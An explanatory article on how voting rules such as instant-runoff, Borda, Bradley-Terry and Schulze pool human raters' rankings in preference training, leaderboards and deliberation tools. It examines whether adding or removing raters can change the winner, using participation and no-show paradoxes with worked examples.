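# Robustness of pooled rater rankings to adding or removing raters

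## How raters' rankings are pooled to choose a winner

Developers of language models often want to know which of several answers people prefer. They show raters a prompt and the answers, ask each rater to rank the answers or compare them two at a time, and apply a rule that turns these judgments into one winner. This procedure is an election in which the raters are the voters and the candidates are either single responses or whole models competing for the top of a leaderboard. Much of social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, therefore applies to it. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should use this theory to decide whose feedback to collect and how to combine it.

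Unlike an electoral roll, which usually closes before the count, a rater pool often keeps changing. New raters join halfway through, quality checks remove some, and others leave questions blank. Any of these can change the winner. Often that is harmless or even right. For example, if ten people who like long answers join, a longer answer should do better. But adding a rater's ranking can also change the winner to an output she likes less, in which case she would have done better not to take part. A rule that never does this may still change the winner whenever a few raters join or leave.

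### Who is in the pool

The best-known use of such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training a language model towards outputs that people prefer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps. First, raters rank outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, the developer merges the judgments where several raters judged the same output. Third, a separate reward model learns from the results to score any output. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Some developers skip the merging and train the reward model on every judgment, which combines them implicitly. Conitzer and colleagues consider this an opaque or flawed way to aggregate preferences when the raters are diverse.

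Raters mostly come from crowdwork platforms and contractors such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI, and developers start excluding people during recruitment. When OpenAI's researchers recruited raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, they compared candidates' judgments with their own. According to Coyne, they "soft" rejected people who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

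Other checks screen for carelessness or confusion. The most common is an attention check, a question with an obvious answer that catches raters who click without reading. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) used a stricter check. It asked 60 Mechanical Turk raters for two probabilities per pair of images, that X is preferable to Y and that Y is preferable to X, which should add up to about 1. Excluding everyone whose sum exceeded 1.1 on any of four pairs left 29 raters. The check did not depend on which image a rater preferred, but it still affected the results, because the remaining raters were more certain of their preferences and the measured differences grew.

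Filtering on disagreement, by contrast, keeps or removes a judgment based on its content. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset for training reward models, used about 1,000 annotators, collected up to five annotations per sample and kept the three that agreed most. All stages of filtering together removed about half of the annotations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also kept the three closest annotations, and discarded the whole sample if those three lay more than two points apart. Such filters remove annotators who disagreed with the others. Disagreement is common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 response pairs, annotators disagreed about the better response in about 39% of pairs, leaving aside pairs where everyone was close to indifferent.

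In 2022 work that Coyne discusses, Anthropic's researchers did not select raters on agreement and banned only a small number for very poor work. Coyne thinks the right policy depends on what the raters are for. Removing those who diverge makes sense if they are there to extend the developer's own judgment to new cases, but it defeats the purpose if they are there to represent a population.

Pools also grow while the count is running. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, a public platform of the same name where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Participants can join a deliberation at any time unless its creator has closed it. Agents can also add new candidate statements, which existing ballots don't yet rank. The platform inserts each new statement at the median rank of every existing ballot and then recomputes the winner. The statement stays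 at that rank on each ballot until the agent revises it.

Incomplete rankings are normal in preference training. Textbook voting theory tends to assume that every voter ranks every candidate, but Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that each rater sees only a small subset of outputs and each output reaches only a small subset of raters. A developer can use a rule that accepts partial ballots, guess the missing ranks, or discard incomplete ballots, and this choice can decide the outcome. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) gives an example in which one incomplete ranking adds a vote for model A over model B, which changes the majority between them and therefore the overall result.

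### Counting one profile

Suppose fifteen raters rank three outputs for the same prompt. Output A is terse, B is of medium length and C is long. Voting theorists call the full list of rankings a profile.

| Raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 1 | B | A | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

If only first places counted, C would win with 6, against 5 for B and 4 for A, even though nine of the fifteen raters prefer B to C. Ranked ballots are meant to prevent this kind of result.

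*Instant-runoff voting* (IRV), also known as ranked-choice voting, starts from the same first-place counts. It eliminates the output with the fewest ballots, passes each of those ballots to the next remaining output listed on it, and repeats until one output remains. Here IRV eliminates A first, with 4 ballots. All four list B second, so B rises to 9 and beats C by 9 to 6. B had only one more ballot than A in the first round, and adding two raters is enough to change the winner.

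The *Borda count* uses every position on the ballot. Each rater gives an output one point for every output ranked below it, so with three outputs a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. A gets 8 points from the four raters who put it first and 1 from the rater who put it second, for a total of 9. C gets 12 points from six first places and 4 from four second places, for a total of 16. Nobody ranks B last, so it gets 2 points from each of five raters and 1 from each of the other ten, and wins with 20.

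A third approach compares the outputs two at a time. An output is the *Condorcet winner* if it beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, and a *Condorcet rule* is any rule that selects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. B beats A by 11 to 4 and C by 9 to 6, so every Condorcet rule selects B.

The *Bradley-Terry model* needs no rankings at all, only the results of individual comparisons. It gives each output $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and assumes that

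$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}.$$

Two candidates with equal scores have an even chance of winning against each other, and a one-point lead raises the leader's chance to about 73%. Only the differences between scores affect these chances, so whoever fits the model has to fix one score. The usual fitting method is maximum likelihood, which finds the scores that make the observed results most probable.

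Each of the fifteen ballots contains three comparisons, 45 in all. With A's score fixed at 0, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives C about 0.67 and B about 1.04. These scores imply that B beats C about 59% of the time, close to the actual 9 out of 15. The order must match the Borda order because, when every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks outputs by how many comparisons they win, and on complete ballots that number is the Borda total. Dai and Fleisig credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with interpreting the fit as a form of Borda count. The two orders can differ when some pairs are compared more often than others, as is usual in practice, and the scores then respond to new raters differently from Borda totals.

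All four methods choose B on this profile, but they don't always agree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters: 4 rank the outputs ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA. Borda picks C, with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. IRV eliminates C first because it has the fewest first places (6), and A then beats B by 12 to 11. There is no Condorcet winner, because majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8).

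A Condorcet rule needs an extra procedure for such cycles. One such rule, *ranked pairs*, accepts majorities from strongest to weakest and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. It therefore ignores the narrow majority for A over B, and B wins. So the winner can depend on the choice of rule even when no rater joins or leaves.

### Which rules are in use

Most preference training relies on Bradley-Terry, which Dai and Fleisig call the standard assumption about how raters' comparisons arise. A reward model replaces the list of scores. It assigns a number to any prompt and response, including responses that no rater has seen, and training fits those numbers to the raters' comparisons using the formula above. The "winner" in this setting is the output with the highest predicted score.

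Public leaderboards use the Bradley-Terry model more directly. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, a user submits a prompt, sees responses from two AI models, and picks one or declares a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the platform uses Bradley-Terry to turn these votes into rankings because it has a good record with pairwise comparisons, is quick to compute, and can include other factors such as writing style. Arena has also published the ranking code behind all its leaderboards, which can reweight the data to treat AI models with fewer comparisons fairly. Outsiders can therefore check the method, but they cannot recompute the rankings from the full set of votes, because Arena commits to releasing only a fraction of them in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy page it updated in April 2026.

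The basic model does not allow for ties. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that Chatbot Arena handled this by counting each tie as one win and one loss, and each clear result as two matches with the same outcome. Chatbot Arena also rescales the scores on its public page, which does not change the order of the models.

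Ranked ballots from people are more common in deliberation tools. The most prominent is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements a divided group might jointly endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it mainly on groups of about five. They describe its voting rule as independent of clones, a property that is supposed to stop very similar statements from splitting the vote. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give the *Schulze method* as an example of the rule. This Condorcet rule resolves cycles by comparing chains of head-to-head wins, where each chain is only as strong as its weakest win.

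Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) state more definitely, in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, that the Habermas Machine applies the Schulze method twice. A model first predicts how each member would rank 16 sampled statements, and Schulze picks one. Once this process has produced four statements, the members rank those four themselves and Schulze picks again. The common description of the Habermas Machine as a Schulze system therefore seems accurate. In a group of five, each member is a fifth of the electorate, so one absence could matter a good deal.

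Chooi and colleagues don't think Schulze suits a tool meant to find common ground, because a rule that follows majorities can override a minority completely. They imagine 99 neutral statements that the group regards as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, independence of clones guarantees that it wins. They add that the property covers only exact clones, so statements that are merely similar can still affect the result. Habermolt nevertheless applies Schulze to rankings that its users' agents produce.

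For *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), an older open dataset for training assistants, several people independently ranked each set of replies. The developers merged the rankings using ranked pairs, another Condorcet rule.

The Borda count and IRV appear in recent research, largely with language models as the raters. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025) uses Borda points to combine model judges' verdicts on competing systems. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina and colleagues (2026) asked four models to rank the values expressed in interviews. They then merged the rankings from every group of three models by Borda, by majority vote and by Kemeny-Young, which looks for the ranking closest to all the ballots. All three methods beat the average single model, and Borda and majority vote improved on it by almost the same amount. *LLMs Judge Themselves*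 includes IRV among the many rules it covers.

In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025), the ballots are rankings of possible answers that one model produces over repeated attempts at a question. In the paper's worked example for IRV, three ballots rank the answers abc, two bca and three cab. IRV eliminates b and elects c over a by 5 to 3. A Borda count of the same ballots would choose a, with 9 points to 8 for c. IRV seems to be rare in AI work where people do the ranking, and most of what researchers know about its behaviour comes from political elections and theory.

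## What participation requires, and why it matters when raters are paid

Of the same fifteen raters as before, four rank the outputs ABC, one BAC, four BCA and six CBA. B wins under every method. If the developer uses the Borda count and five more raters join, all with the ranking CBA, C overtakes B by 26 points to 25. Nothing has gone wrong here, because the new raters all like C best.

Under IRV, raters can get a worse result by taking part than by staying away. Suppose only two raters arrive, both with the ranking ABC. The first-place counts become 6 for A, 5 for B and 6 for C, so IRV eliminates B. Four of B's five ballots go to C, which beats A by 10 to 7. The newcomers rank C last, and if they had stayed away, their second choice, B, would have won.

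The IRV count violates a requirement called participation. Several similar requirements are easy to confuse with it, but a rule can satisfy one and fail another.

### Winner invariance and participation

A winner is *invariant* to k raters joining if it still wins whatever rankings they submit, and to k raters leaving if it still wins whichever k leave. The Borda winner above, B, is invariant to one rater joining, because one rater can cut its four-point lead by at most two points. It is not invariant to three joining, because three raters with the ranking CAB would put C ahead by 22 points to 20.

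No useful rule can guarantee that adding or removing one rater will never change the winner. If a rule did guarantee this, a developer could turn any pool into any other by adding and removing raters one at a time, and the winner would stay the same throughout. The rule would therefore choose the same winner regardless of the ballots.

Participation asks for less. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, define it for rules that always name a single winner, which means that the rule includes a way of breaking ties. Write $R$ for a profile, $f(R)$ for the winner, and $\succcurlyeq_j$ ("at least as good as") for the ranking of a rater $j$ who is not yet in the pool. The rule satisfies participation if, for every profile and every such rater,

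$$f(R + \succcurlyeq_j) \succcurlyeq_j f(R).$$

Participation requires that a rater like the winner chosen with her ballot at least as much as the winner chosen without it. Equivalently, a rater who leaves, or whom a quality filter removes, never gets a winner she likes better as a result. The condition doesn't protect other raters. When the five CBA raters make C the Borda winner instead of B, the four ABC raters get their last choice instead of their second, but this doesn't violate participation.

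Participation can't fail on a profile where adding or removing raters leaves the winner unchanged. The converse doesn't hold, because the Borda count satisfies participation on every profile, yet its winner can change whenever the top scores are close.

### One rater or a whole batch

Developers often recruit raters in batches. If everyone in a batch has the same ranking, participation for one rater implies participation for the whole batch, because each arrival leaves the winner no worse by the ranking they share. So IRV must also fail for a single rater at some point as the number of raters goes from fifteen to seventeen. With sixteen raters, A and B tie on five first places each. If the tie-break eliminates A, B still wins, and the winner becomes worse by the newcomers' ranking when the second one joins. If it eliminates B, this happens when the first one joins.

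When a group of raters has mixed opinions, the sensible version of group participation forbids only cases in which every member would have preferred the winner chosen without the group. A rule that no member ever lose out would be impossible to meet, since two raters with opposite rankings can't both prefer the new winner when the winner changes.

Participation for one rater does not guarantee this. Suppose Ann ranks four outputs ABCD and Ben ranks them DBCA. B wins without them, A wins if only Ann joins, D if only Ben joins, and C if both do. If Ann joins first, she changes the winner from B to A, which she prefers, and Ben then changes it from A to C, which he prefers. Each also gains by joining if Ben goes first. But together they have replaced B with C, and both prefer B. The example is contrived, but a rule that counts only these two ballots can behave this way and still satisfy participation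 everywhere, so the group version is a separate requirement.

Scoring rules such as Borda, which give points by position and add them up, satisfy both versions. If every newcomer ranks X above Z, each gives X at least as many points as Z, so Z cannot overtake X.

### Requirements that resemble participation

Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Split Cycle*, focus on two weaker requirements that concern only the top and bottom of a ballot. *Positive involvement* requires that adding raters who rank the current winner first never makes it lose. *Negative involvement* requires that adding raters who rank an output last never makes it win. Participation implies both, because a rater whose favourite is already winning would like any other winner less, and a rater who ranks an output last would like any other winner more.

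The two-rater IRV example violates negative involvement, but IRV satisfies positive involvement, so positive involvement doesn't imply negative involvement. For a failure of positive involvement, Holliday and Pacuit adapt an example from the economist Hervé Moulin. The rule holds a majority vote between A and B, then another between the winner and C. With two raters at ABC, two at BCA and one at CAB, A beats B by 3 to 2, then C beats A by 3 to 2. Adding two raters with the ranking CBA makes C lose even though both rank it first, because B now beats A by 4 to 3 and then beats C by 4 to 3.

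The term "no-show paradox" has more than one meaning. According to Holliday and Pacuit, Fishburn and Brams coined it in 1983 for failures of negative involvement, and Moulin's 1988 paper used it instead for failures of participation. Some authors now call failures of positive or negative involvement the "strong" no-show paradox.

*Reinforcement* requires that if two separate pools choose the same winner, the merged pool chooses it too. It doesn't imply participation on its own, though people sometimes describe it as a stronger form of participation. For example, a perverse scoring rule could give 2 points for first place, none for the middle and 1 for last. Merging two pools adds their totals, so reinforcement holds. But a rater who joins a pool helps her last choice against her second choice, so participation can fail.

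Participation does not imply reinforcement either. *Maximin* is a Condorcet rule that picks the output whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad. As Brandt and colleagues report, Moulin proved that it satisfies participation when there are only three outputs and ties are broken in a fixed order. Suppose one pool has three raters who rank the outputs ABC and two who rank them BAC, so A wins every head-to-head vote. A second pool has four raters at ACB, three at CBA and three at BAC. Its majorities form a cycle, and A wins because its only loss is by 6 to 4, while B and C each lose one vote by 7 to 3. When the pools are merged, B beats both A and C by 8 to 7, so B wins even though A won each pool separately.

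*Monotonicity* requires that, in a fixed pool, a winning output cannot lose because raters move it up their rankings without reordering the other outputs. It differs from positive involvement, which IRV satisfies even though it fails monotonicity. In the seventeen-rater pool, C wins under IRV. If the two newcomers moved C from last to first, A would have only four first places and be eliminated, and B would then beat C by 9 to 8. Ranked pairs and Schulze are monotonic but fail positive involvement.

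*Strategy-proofness* also keeps the pool fixed. It requires that no rater can get a winner she prefers by misreporting her ranking. Borda satisfies participation but is not strategy-proof. In the original pool of fifteen, if five of the six CBA raters report CAB instead, B falls to 15 points and C wins with 16. Conversely, a rule that picks A when the number of raters is even and B when it is odd is strategy-proof but fails participation. Nobody can gain by lying, because the rankings don't affect the result, but a rater who prefers A gets a worse result by joining an even pool.

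The table compares five rules. The entries for involvement and monotonicity come from Holliday and Pacuit, except those for Borda, which follow from how its points add up.

| Rule | Positive involvement | Negative involvement | Participation | Reinforcement | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| IRV | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Ranked pairs | no | no | no | no | yes |
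| Schulze | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Maximin | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

A "no" means that the rule fails on some profile, which may be rare. Ranked pairs, Schulze and maximin fail participation only when there are four or more outputs. Moulin proved that no Condorcet rule can always satisfy participation in that case. None of the five rules is strategy-proof.

### Whether a failure is a defect

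Critics usually object that the no-show paradox gives voters a reason to stay at home. Brandt and colleagues call the appeal of participation evident wherever taking part is voluntary. The objection rests on three assumptions that fit paid raters poorly: that voters care which candidate wins, can tell when their ballot is likely to backfire, and are free to abstain.

The first requirement is that raters care about the result, but a flat rate gives them no stake in which output comes first. The annotators in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) are fairly typical. The researchers paid them the usual rate for student workers and tested their understanding with gold questions, whose answers the researchers already knew. An annotator who skipped questions to improve the result would more likely lose the job.

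She would also need to know a lot about the other raters. *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (2026) argues that some voters can easily compute a probabilistic case for abstaining under IRV, but only if they know the alternatives' positions and the distribution of voters. A crowdworker who sees a few pairs of responses knows neither, so the incentive argument looks weak for ordinary annotation work. It is stronger on a platform like Habermolt or in a Habermas Machine session, where participants want a particular statement to win.

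Holliday and Pacuit argue that a voting method is faulty if it drops a candidate because more people rank it first, even if voters always turn up and vote sincerely. Their objection is that the method responds in the wrong direction to unequivocal support. They don't base it on incentives, because every reasonable voting method rewards some kind of strategic behaviour, so that alone doesn't distinguish this fault.

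This evidential argument applies unchanged to paid raters. In the IRV example, the developer learned that two more people think C is the worst of the three outputs, which gives no reason to think C better than B. Both also ranked A above B, and a defender of IRV could reply that this eliminated B. That explains the result, but it isn't evidence that C is better than B.

The argument is much weaker for participation in full. Holliday and Pacuit consider that requirement problematic because of majority cycles. Suppose X is winning and new raters arrive with the ranking WXYZ. They prefer X to Y, so under participation their ballots must not make Y win. But their ballots also strengthen W against X and Y against Z. If W now beats X by a large enough margin to eliminate it, and Z no longer beats Y by a large enough margin to eliminate Y, Y can win. Each of these effects is a reasonable response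 to the new raters' preferences. The new ballots can even put Y in exactly the position X held before, with the other outputs' names exchanged, so a rule that treats all outputs alike has to switch from X to Y.

That seems right, so the kind of failure matters. A rule uses a rater's report backwards if her ballot makes her last choice win, but if her ballot replaces her second choice with her third as the winner in a four-way cycle, the rule may only have weighed one part of her ballot against another. On this reading, these failures count little against maximin but do count against IRV, ranked pairs and Schulze.

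### What the raters are there to do

How serious a backwards result is also depends on why the developer asked raters in the first place. Coyne distinguishes three answers.

On the *extension* view, raters apply the developer's own judgment to new cases. The InstructGPT researchers wrote openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. A rater then has no complaint on her own behalf if her ballot backfires, because it was not meant to express her own wishes. The developer may have a complaint, because a rater who puts C last is predicting that the developer would put it last, and it makes no sense to select C because of that prediction. But the damage is limited, since on this view the developer is free to overrule the raters whenever the result looks wrong.

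On the *evidence* view, raters tell the developer something it doesn't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether a phrase is offensive. The evidential argument applies fully to facts but less clearly to community opinion, where the raters are a sample and the developer wants to know what the whole population would say. If the population would also settle the matter by IRV, a sample that reproduces one of IRV's odd results has served its purpose. It matters more whether a different sample would have produced another winner, which is a question about invariance. For such cases, Coyne advises keeping a scalar measure, such as the percentage who find the phrase offensive, rather than reducing the answers to a single verdict.

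The *authority* view holds that raters have standing to decide, much as a jury or a legislature does. Coyne thinks it suits politically controversial questions, such as whether a model should take a stance on who won an election. On this view, a backwards result wrongs the people whose ballots produced it, whether or not they noticed and however much they were paid. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned similarly about elections in 2008. It ruled against a seat-allocation procedure under which a party could lose seats by gaining votes, and rejected the defence that voters could hardly predict or exploit the effect.

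Coyne adds that this authority belongs only to a random or representative group, not to a lone annotator, and only if the developer has agreed to be bound. On this view, the group version of participation seems more relevant, because if the people who stand in for some part of the public would all have done better by staying out, the procedure has failed that part of the public.

### Raters as noisy instruments

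A sceptic might say that all of this takes individual ballots too seriously, because raters make mistakes and hold some of their stated preferences only weakly. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes experiments in which annotators did not notice that the researchers had swapped their choices. Reward models learned the resulting errors without any visible change in the standard metrics. If ballots are unreliable, one odd response by a rule to two ballots may not matter, and the developer should use whichever rule finds the best output most often.

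Treating annotators as noisy sensors is reasonable for factual questions. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, object to treating them purely this way, but their objection is about subjective matters on which people can legitimately disagree. Even if we accept the sceptic's view, some rules are still unacceptable, because noise justifies giving each rater's judgment less weight but not counting it in the wrong direction.

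Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) made this precise in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (first presented in 2005). They assume that one output is truly the best and that each ballot is a noisy report of it. A *noise model* gives the probability of every possible ballot for each possible truth. The maximum likelihood estimate is the output that makes the observed ballots most probable. They ask which voting rules always return that estimate under some noise model. They require raters to err independently of each other and to share the same error pattern.

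Every scoring rule passes. For Borda, let the probability of a ballot be proportional to 2 raised to the number of points it gives the best output. With three outputs, a rater then puts the best one first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7. Ballots are independent, so their probabilities multiply and the points in the exponents add. For the original fifteen ballots, the likelihoods of B, C and A are proportional to $2^{20}$, $2^{16}$ and $2^{9}$. The ballots are therefore sixteen times as probable if B is best as if C is, and a new rater who ranks B above C increases that ratio.

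The perverse rule that gives 2, 0 and 1 points for first, middle and last place also passes. Its noise model has raters putting the best output last twice as often as in the middle. The evidential argument therefore relies on an assumption about raters, usually a safe one, that a last place is a worse sign than any other place.

Conitzer and Sandholm use reinforcement to show that a rule is not a maximum likelihood estimator. If output A has the highest likelihood on each of two sets of ballots, it also has the highest likelihood on the combined set, because the combined likelihood is the product of the two. A rule that picks A on each set but something else on the combined set therefore cannot be a maximum likelihood estimator under any noise model of this kind.

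IRV, which the paper calls STV, can pick the same winner in two separate pools of raters and a different winner when the pools are combined. In the first pool of the paper's example, three raters rank the items CAB, four rank them ABC and six rank them BAC. IRV eliminates C, and A then beats B by 7 to 6. The second pool is the same with B and C exchanged, so IRV eliminates B and A beats C by 7 to 6. When the 26 ballots are combined, A has 8 first places and B and C have 9 each, so IRV eliminates A in the first round.

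The result is different if the aim is to estimate a complete ranking. Conitzer and Sandholm construct a noise model for which IRV's order of elimination, read backwards, is the most likely ranking. In that model, raters hardly ever put the worst output first, and errors higher up the order carry much milder penalties. The two results are consistent because the most probable ranking need not begin with the output that is most likely to be best, just as the most common full name in a country need not contain its most common first name. The ranking result therefore doesn't support using IRV to pick a single winner.

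Ranked pairs and maximin fail on both counts, as do Copeland and Bucklin, which the paper also examines. Kemeny-Young is the best-known Condorcet rule with a statistical justification. It estimates a ranking by assuming that a rater gets each pair right with the same probability, above one half. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) lists the independence conditions behind this approach, one of which is that a rater's opinion on one pair is independent of her opinion on every other pair. This condition permits cyclic ballots, in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

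None of this shows how often IRV would miss the best output in practice, and the gap could be small. The theorem also depends heavily on the independence assumption, since Conitzer and Sandholm prove that without it every voting rule is a maximum likelihood estimator for some noise model. Real raters are not independent. The InstructGPT researchers answered labelers' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and Anthropic's team kept a Slack channel for the same purpose. Raters who discuss a case may all make the same mistake. So the theorem is better evidence against using IRV to pick a single winner than for the accuracy of Borda.

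### Measuring participation as a rate

Bachmann and colleagues propose extending participation from voting rules to AI systems and testing the systems for it directly. They treat a deployed system as a function $f(X, P_1, \ldots, P_n)$, where $X$ is a user's input and each $P_i$ states what one stakeholder wants from the outputs. In their example, a chatbot advises school students about university courses. The education authorities want it to cover both public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships, and several universities want it to promote them. Participation requires that no stakeholder do worse by stating a preference than by saying nothing.

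The inequality printed in the paper has the two outcomes the wrong way round, although the wording beside it is correct. In the direction that Brandt and colleagues give, the requirement for stakeholder $i$ is

$$f(X, P_1, \ldots, P_n) \succcurlyeq_i f(X, P_1, \ldots, P_{i-1}, P_{i+1}, \ldots, P_n).$$

Nobody could prove this for a large language model, whose answers vary from one run to the next. Bachmann and colleagues therefore suggest collecting a set of test inputs, removing each stakeholder from each input in turn, and recording the share of these checks in which the inequality holds. One check would compare the chatbot's answers with and without the parents' request. Someone or something has to judge which answer the parents would prefer, and the paper suggests that a reward model could do this.

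A rate is a good idea, but a high score is easy to misread. A system that ignores its stakeholders and always gives the same answer to the same question scores 100%, because removing one never changes the answer. If it instead answered at random, it would score around 50% if ties are rare, since either answer is equally likely to be the better one. So the rate means little without a second figure for how often a stakeholder's input changes the answer.

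Removing raters one at a time can also miss failures that appear only when several leave together. In the earlier example of seventeen raters, where IRV chose C, leaving out one of the six ABC raters creates a tie between A and B for last place. If the tie-break eliminates A, B wins, so each of the six would get a better result by leaving, and the participation rate is 11 out of 17. If it eliminates B, C wins whichever single rater drops out, and the rate is 17 out of 17. Removing two ABC raters at once makes B win under either tie-break.

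Tests on groups can therefore find far more failures than tests on individuals. In the simulations of *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*, the likelihood of a group no-show paradox under IRV could exceed 95% with eight to ten alternatives. Bachmann and colleagues give no comparable figures for AI systems in their proposal. They leave the benchmarks to future work and expect any score to depend heavily on the test inputs.

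## How instant-runoff voting can turn a rater's ballot against her

When two raters with the ranking ABC join the pool of fifteen, the IRV winner changes from B to C, the output they like least, even though their ballots increase B's majority over C. The other methods still choose B. The Borda totals become 13 for A, 22 for B and 16 for C, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives the same order. B also wins both of its head-to-head votes by 11 to 6.

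### The order of elimination

IRV counts a ballot only for the highest-ranked output still in the running. While A remains, an ABC ballot counts for A, and the rater's preference for B over C has no effect. Without the newcomers, A is eliminated first and its ballots put B ahead of C. The newcomers' ballots lift their favourite, A, above B, so B is eliminated instead and most of its ballots go to C. C, the newcomers' last choice, then wins because only B could have beaten it.

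The result depends on how many raters with this ranking join.

| ABC raters who join | First places (A, B, C) | Out first | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 5, 6 | A | B beats C, 9–6 |
| 1 | 5, 5, 6 | A or B, by tie-break | B or C wins |
| 2 | 6, 5, 6 | B | C beats A, 10–7 |
| 4 | 8, 5, 6 | B | C beats A, 10–9 |
| 5 | 9, 5, 6 | B | A and C tie, 10–10 |
| 6 | 10, 5, 6 | B | A beats C, 11–10 |

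If a developer kept recruiting raters of this kind, the winner would change from those raters' second choice to their last, and then to their first.

McCune and Wilson (2024), in *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections*, derive the exact range for any three-way contest. Let B be the IRV winner, C the output with the most first places and A the one with the fewest. Write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for their first-place counts, and $n_{BCA}$ for the number of raters with the ranking BCA. Then $z$ newcomers with the ranking ABC make C win when

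$$b - a < z < c + n_{BCA} - a - n_{BAC}.$$

The left inequality ensures that A overtakes B, and the right one ensures that C still beats A after B's ballots transfer. In the pool of fifteen the limits are 1 and 5, so C wins if two, three or four newcomers join. A whole number fits between the limits whenever $c > 2n_{BAC} + 1$, which holds here because 6 > 3.

With three outputs, the reversal can happen only if the output that gains originally led on first places and then lost the final round. The newcomers rank this output last, so they add nothing to its first places. If it started with the fewest, it still goes out first. If it started second, behind the IRV winner, it either drops to third and goes out or meets the same winner in the final round with a larger deficit than before. This failure therefore cannot occur in a pool whose IRV winner also has the most first places.

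The newcomers' favorite output can start with very little support. In a 2023 Minneapolis city council election, the last three candidates were Stevenson with 3,640 first-place votes, Jenkins with 3,591 and White with 668. White was eliminated, and Jenkins beat Stevenson by 3,894 to 3,856. McCune and Wilson calculate that 3,000 extra ballots ranking White first, Jenkins second and Stevenson last would have eliminated Jenkins and elected Stevenson. But the district had only 7,899 voters, and they accept that there probably weren't 3,000 White supporters who stayed home.

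Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams introduced the problem in 1983 with a story that Holliday and Pacuit retell. Two voters miss an IRV election because their car breaks down, and later realise that their least favourite candidate would have won if they had voted. The two ABC raters are in the same position, except that they did take part.

### Why extra first places never hurt the winner

If X wins under IRV, adding raters who all rank X first can't make X lose, however they rank the other outputs. In the first round, the new ballots raise X's count and leave every other count unchanged. The output that previously had the fewest ballots was not X, so it still has the fewest and is eliminated. Its ballots pass to the same outputs as before.

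The second round then begins with the same outputs as without the newcomers, and again only X's count is higher. The same argument applies in every later round, so the order of elimination never changes and X still wins. Ties make no difference if IRV breaks them by a fixed order, because the extra ballots can only lift X out of a tie for last place. IRV therefore satisfies positive involvement.

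The proof relies on the new ballots staying with X throughout, so that IRV never counts their lower ranks. The ABC ballots went to A, which was not winning, so they could change which output was eliminated. With three outputs, this is the only way a group with identical ballots can get a worse result by joining. Joining can't make their first choice lose if it was already winning, so the only possible harm is a change of winner from their second choice to their third.

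The guarantee also doesn't extend to choosing several winners, such as the best three outputs. McCune and Wilson note that the *single transferable vote* (STV), the multi-winner version of IRV, fails positive involvement.

### Two pools that agree

IRV fails reinforcement through the same mechanism. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (McCune and Wilson, 2025) describes a family of examples, including one with pools of 9 and 14 ballots. Suppose each pool comes from a separate batch of raters.

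| | ABC | BAC | CAB | CBA | Out first | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | A | B beats C, 5–4 |
| Second batch | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 | C | B beats A, 8–6 |
| Merged | 8 | 9 | 4 | 2 | C | A beats B, 12–11 |

B wins each batch separately but loses when they are merged. In the first batch, B never faces A. The merged count eliminates C first, so B must face A on all 23 ballots, including four from the first batch that rank C first and A above B.

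Reinforcement can fail only if the two batches eliminate outputs in different orders. If both eliminate the same output in each round, that output also has the fewest ballots in the merged pool. Reinforcement also can't fail if a majority of the merged pool ranks its winner first, because that output must then have a majority in at least one batch.

The merged result is arguably more sensible than the first batch's. Raters in the first batch prefer A to B by 6 to 3 and A to C by 5 to 4, so IRV eliminated that batch's Condorcet winner in the first round. McCune and Wilson suggest that such a case might seem especially unfair to B, since a few ballots from a pool that B won turned its victory into a defeat, but that objection seems weak here.

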